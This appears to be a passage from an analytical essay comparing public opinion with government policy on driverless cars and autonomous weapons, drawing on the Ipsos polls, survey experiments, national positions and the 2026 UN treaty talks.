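State governments match public opinion somewhat better, since more people in every state expect too little federal regulation of AI than too much. The match is still loose. New Yorkers are among the Americans most worried about overregulation, yet their state has one of the country's strictest AI laws and no driverless taxis.

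If the current timetables hold, driverless cars in China will have to drive as well as an attentive human from July 2027, while NHTSA may not finish its own driving standards until January 2029. For up to a year and a half, China would have a binding national test of how driverless cars drive while the United States had none, even though the Chinese public is more accepting of the cars.

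## Public attitudes and competition in autonomous weapons

If competition between countries pushes governments to give up a safeguard anywhere, it is most likely to do so with autonomous weapons, because falling behind in weapons could lose a country a war, while falling behind in robotaxis loses it business. Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, which removes the safeguard of a person's approval before an attack.

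Public attitudes probably constrain governments less on autonomous weapons than on cars. Armed forces can keep their failures secret, and nobody files a public report when a drone attacks the wrong truck. The victims are often foreigners who cannot vote in the country that launched the drone. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) cites campaigners' warning that remote weapons reduce their targets "to data points". This could make such deaths easier for a distant public to accept.

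The acceptance rule *m* ≤ *h*/*k* also becomes ambiguous for autonomous weapons, because it doesn't specify whose injuries count. A robotaxi endangers the same public it serves, but an autonomous weapon might save soldiers on one side and kill more civilians on the other. A voter who counted only the soldiers would consider it very safe.

### The poll in 28 countries

Ipsos conducted the widest poll on these weapons between November 2020 and January 2021, surveying 20,505 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban. Ipsos described the weapons as "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", explained that humans choose the targets of current drones, and asked respondents how they felt about the use of the new weapons in war. On average, 61 percent were opposed, 21 percent were in favour and 17 percent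 had no opinion, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

Opposition was strongest in Sweden (76 percent), Turkey (73) and Hungary (70). Smaller majorities were opposed in five countries that Stop Killer Robots lists among the most active developers: Russia (58), Britain (56), the United States (55), China (53) and Israel (53). India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents, with 56 percent in favour. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) reports that the Indian sample had only 500 people and was more urban, educated or affluent than the population, but that India also had the highest support in the 2018 poll, at 50 percent.

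Two thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Taken literally, this objection is unrelated to risk tolerance, and no safety multiple would satisfy it, since a more accurate weapon is still a machine that kills. The 42 percent who worried about technical failures, however, might change their minds if the weapons proved reliable. Respondents could give several reasons, so these groups overlap.

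### Same respondents, different answers

A newer survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), found more permissive attitudes. Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The most extreme was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". It was the least popular of the six in every country, but its average rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain.

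The survey also asked whether using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable, and whether AI benefits society.

| Country | Autonomous defence system is appropriate (1–7) | Lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable (1–7) | AI benefits society (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.36 | 5.00 |
| China | 4.98 | 4.98 | 5.24 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 5.71 | 4.69 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.73 | 4.45 |
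| France | 4.42 | 5.39 | 4.25 |
| United States | 4.31 | 5.15 | 4.55 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 5.43 | 4.11 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 5.65 | 4.25 |
| Britain | 3.89 | 5.52 | 4.37 |

In eight of the nine countries, people on average leaned toward calling the weapons morally unacceptable but also toward calling one of them appropriate. The most likely reason is that the second question described a defensive system destroying enemy units and did not include the word "lethal". Wording alone can produce a difference that large among the same people in the same month, so it is risky to conclude from the two surveys that opinion has softened since 2021.

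The averages may also be somewhat too high in Europe, because people with strong moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5 percent of respondents said they couldn't assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China.

General views of AI predicted support for military AI better than anything else Jungherr and colleagues measured. Across the nine countries, too, publics that see more benefit to society from AI tend to find the autonomous system more appropriate (Spearman correlation of about 0.78). A public's hawkishness, its general readiness to use military force, barely correlates with how appropriate it finds the system (about −0.12). Britain is the second most hawkish of the nine and the least accepting of the system, while Italy is the least hawkish and the fourth most accepting. Within countries, though, more hawkish people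 supported military AI more.

Part of the 0.78 could come from publics that give high ratings to everything. The same habit might explain why people who saw more risk in AI were slightly *more* supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest instead that some people may fear AI but still want their own army to have it because their enemies will. Their survey can't separate these explanations.

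### What changes people's minds

Experiments can show how circumstances affect public support for autonomous weapons, because they give randomly chosen groups different information. The debate over public opinion began with a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed the weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked a version of Carpenter's question but varied the circumstances described. Americans were more supportive if they read that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them.

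Horowitz later discussed the second result in a lecture. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as saying that once people heard that America's adversaries already had the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away". This overstates the result, because some people still objected even though support rose. The rise in support does suggest that many of those who say machines should never kill don't treat this as an absolute rule. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, argue that opposition may reflect doubts about whether the weapons work as much as moral qualms.

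In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) and the exchange that followed, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only scenarios favourable to the weapons. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz denied that this biased the study. Both have a point. Favourable scenarios are enough to show that circumstances affect public attitudes, since the groups differed only in what they read. But they can't show how the public would react in a real debate, where opponents would also describe weapons that killed the wrong people.

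*Mind over Metal*, a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, included unfavourable information about autonomous weapons. It surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied what they read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The enemy's identity made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall, but information about targeting risks affected people similarly in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*.

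This is the closest thing to a comparison of risk tolerance for weapons, and it resembles Liu's results for cars. Chinese respondents started with a more favourable view but didn't seem less concerned about errors. Higher support in China may therefore come from what people expect of the technology or trust in the army that would use it.

### When a rival arms

The finding about adversaries matters most for the argument about competition because it adds a second causal path, in which one country's autonomous weapons make another country's *public* more tolerant of such weapons.

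This could lead countries to loosen rules they would otherwise keep strict. In the two-country game, country B kept strict rules if its accident cost was 9. Suppose news of A's weapons made B's public more tolerant and cut the cost to 7. Loosening would then give B −2 instead of −3, so it would follow A. A government that already wanted the weapons would have good reason to publicise its rival's programme.

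The evidence for this second route is mostly American. Rosendorf and colleagues varied who the enemy was, not whether it had autonomous weapons, so their experiment does not test it. Jungherr and colleagues cite later work by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel that also links adversaries' behaviour to support for such weapons. People in these studies respond right after reading a sentence or two, and nobody knows how long the effect would last.

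Outside the laboratory, threat seems to matter less. Jungherr and colleagues found that people in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Going from complete trust in Russia to none raised support by only about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Taiwan, which faces a threat from China, was the most accepting of the autonomous defence system, but Finland, which has a long border with Russia, was less accepting than Spain.

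### Publics and governments compared

If public attitudes shaped weapons policy, governments would be more permissive where the public approves of autonomous weapons. India fits this pattern, as it voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and has argued that a binding treaty would be premature.

| Country | Public opinion, 2020–21 | Government position |
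|---|---|---|
| India | 56% in favour | Voted against the 2023 resolution |
| China | 53% opposed | Abstained in 2023; supports a ban on a narrow class of weapons |
| United States | 55% opposed | Voted for the 2023 resolution; opposed treaty negotiations in 2026 |
| Russia | 58% opposed | Voted against the 2023 resolution; opposed treaty negotiations in 2026 |
| Belgium, Brazil and Mexico | More opposed than in favour | Sought a binding treaty in 2026 |

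Russia and the United States are exceptions to this pattern. A Pentagon directive, updated in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. More recently, Anthropic asked for assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons, and the government refused to accept any restrictions (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026).

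China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons with features such as being impossible for a human to stop once launched, so the ban would leave most realistic designs legal. China can therefore support a ban in principle without giving up much military capability.

The European public strongly supported a treaty well before most governments did. *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) reports that almost three in four people in a YouGov poll of ten European countries in October 2019 wanted their government to work for a ban. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign that paid for the poll, noted that none of the ten governments was then working for new international law. By 2026, two of them, Belgium and Ireland, were among the seven countries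 leading the push for a binding treaty. They may have been responding slowly to public opinion, but the same campaigners were lobbying both the public and the governments.

Public approval of autonomous weapons doesn't reliably go with permissive government policy. Opponents outnumbered supporters in 27 of the 28 countries Ipsos polled, so whether the public approves can't explain why these countries' governments disagree so much. The strength of opposition might explain a little, since it was below average in all five major developers. But in 2018 South Koreans were among the most opposed, at 74 percent, and their country was already using weapons with some autonomy, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*. A country's military power and the threats it faces seem to be better guides to its policy.

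### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. But General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and the convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 members can block what most others want.

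The convention's review conference in November, for example, ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. The committee chair proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Delegates instead told a group of government experts to draft an "international instrument" by the end of 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. By the campaigners' count, 98 countries supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

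The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. With that argument, Russia came close to saying that military competition is a reason not to accept a new rule. Neither country weakened an existing rule, so the earlier test for a race would miss this case.

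Bode et al. (2023) argue that without agreed law, the military practices of countries such as China, Russia and the United States will continue to shape what counts as acceptable human control. Ukraine already relies on autonomous drones and ground robots against Russia. An army that is under attack and short of soldiers has a much stronger reason to remove the human operator than a robotaxi company has to remove its safety driver. Neither the Ipsos poll nor the nine-country survey included Ukrainians.
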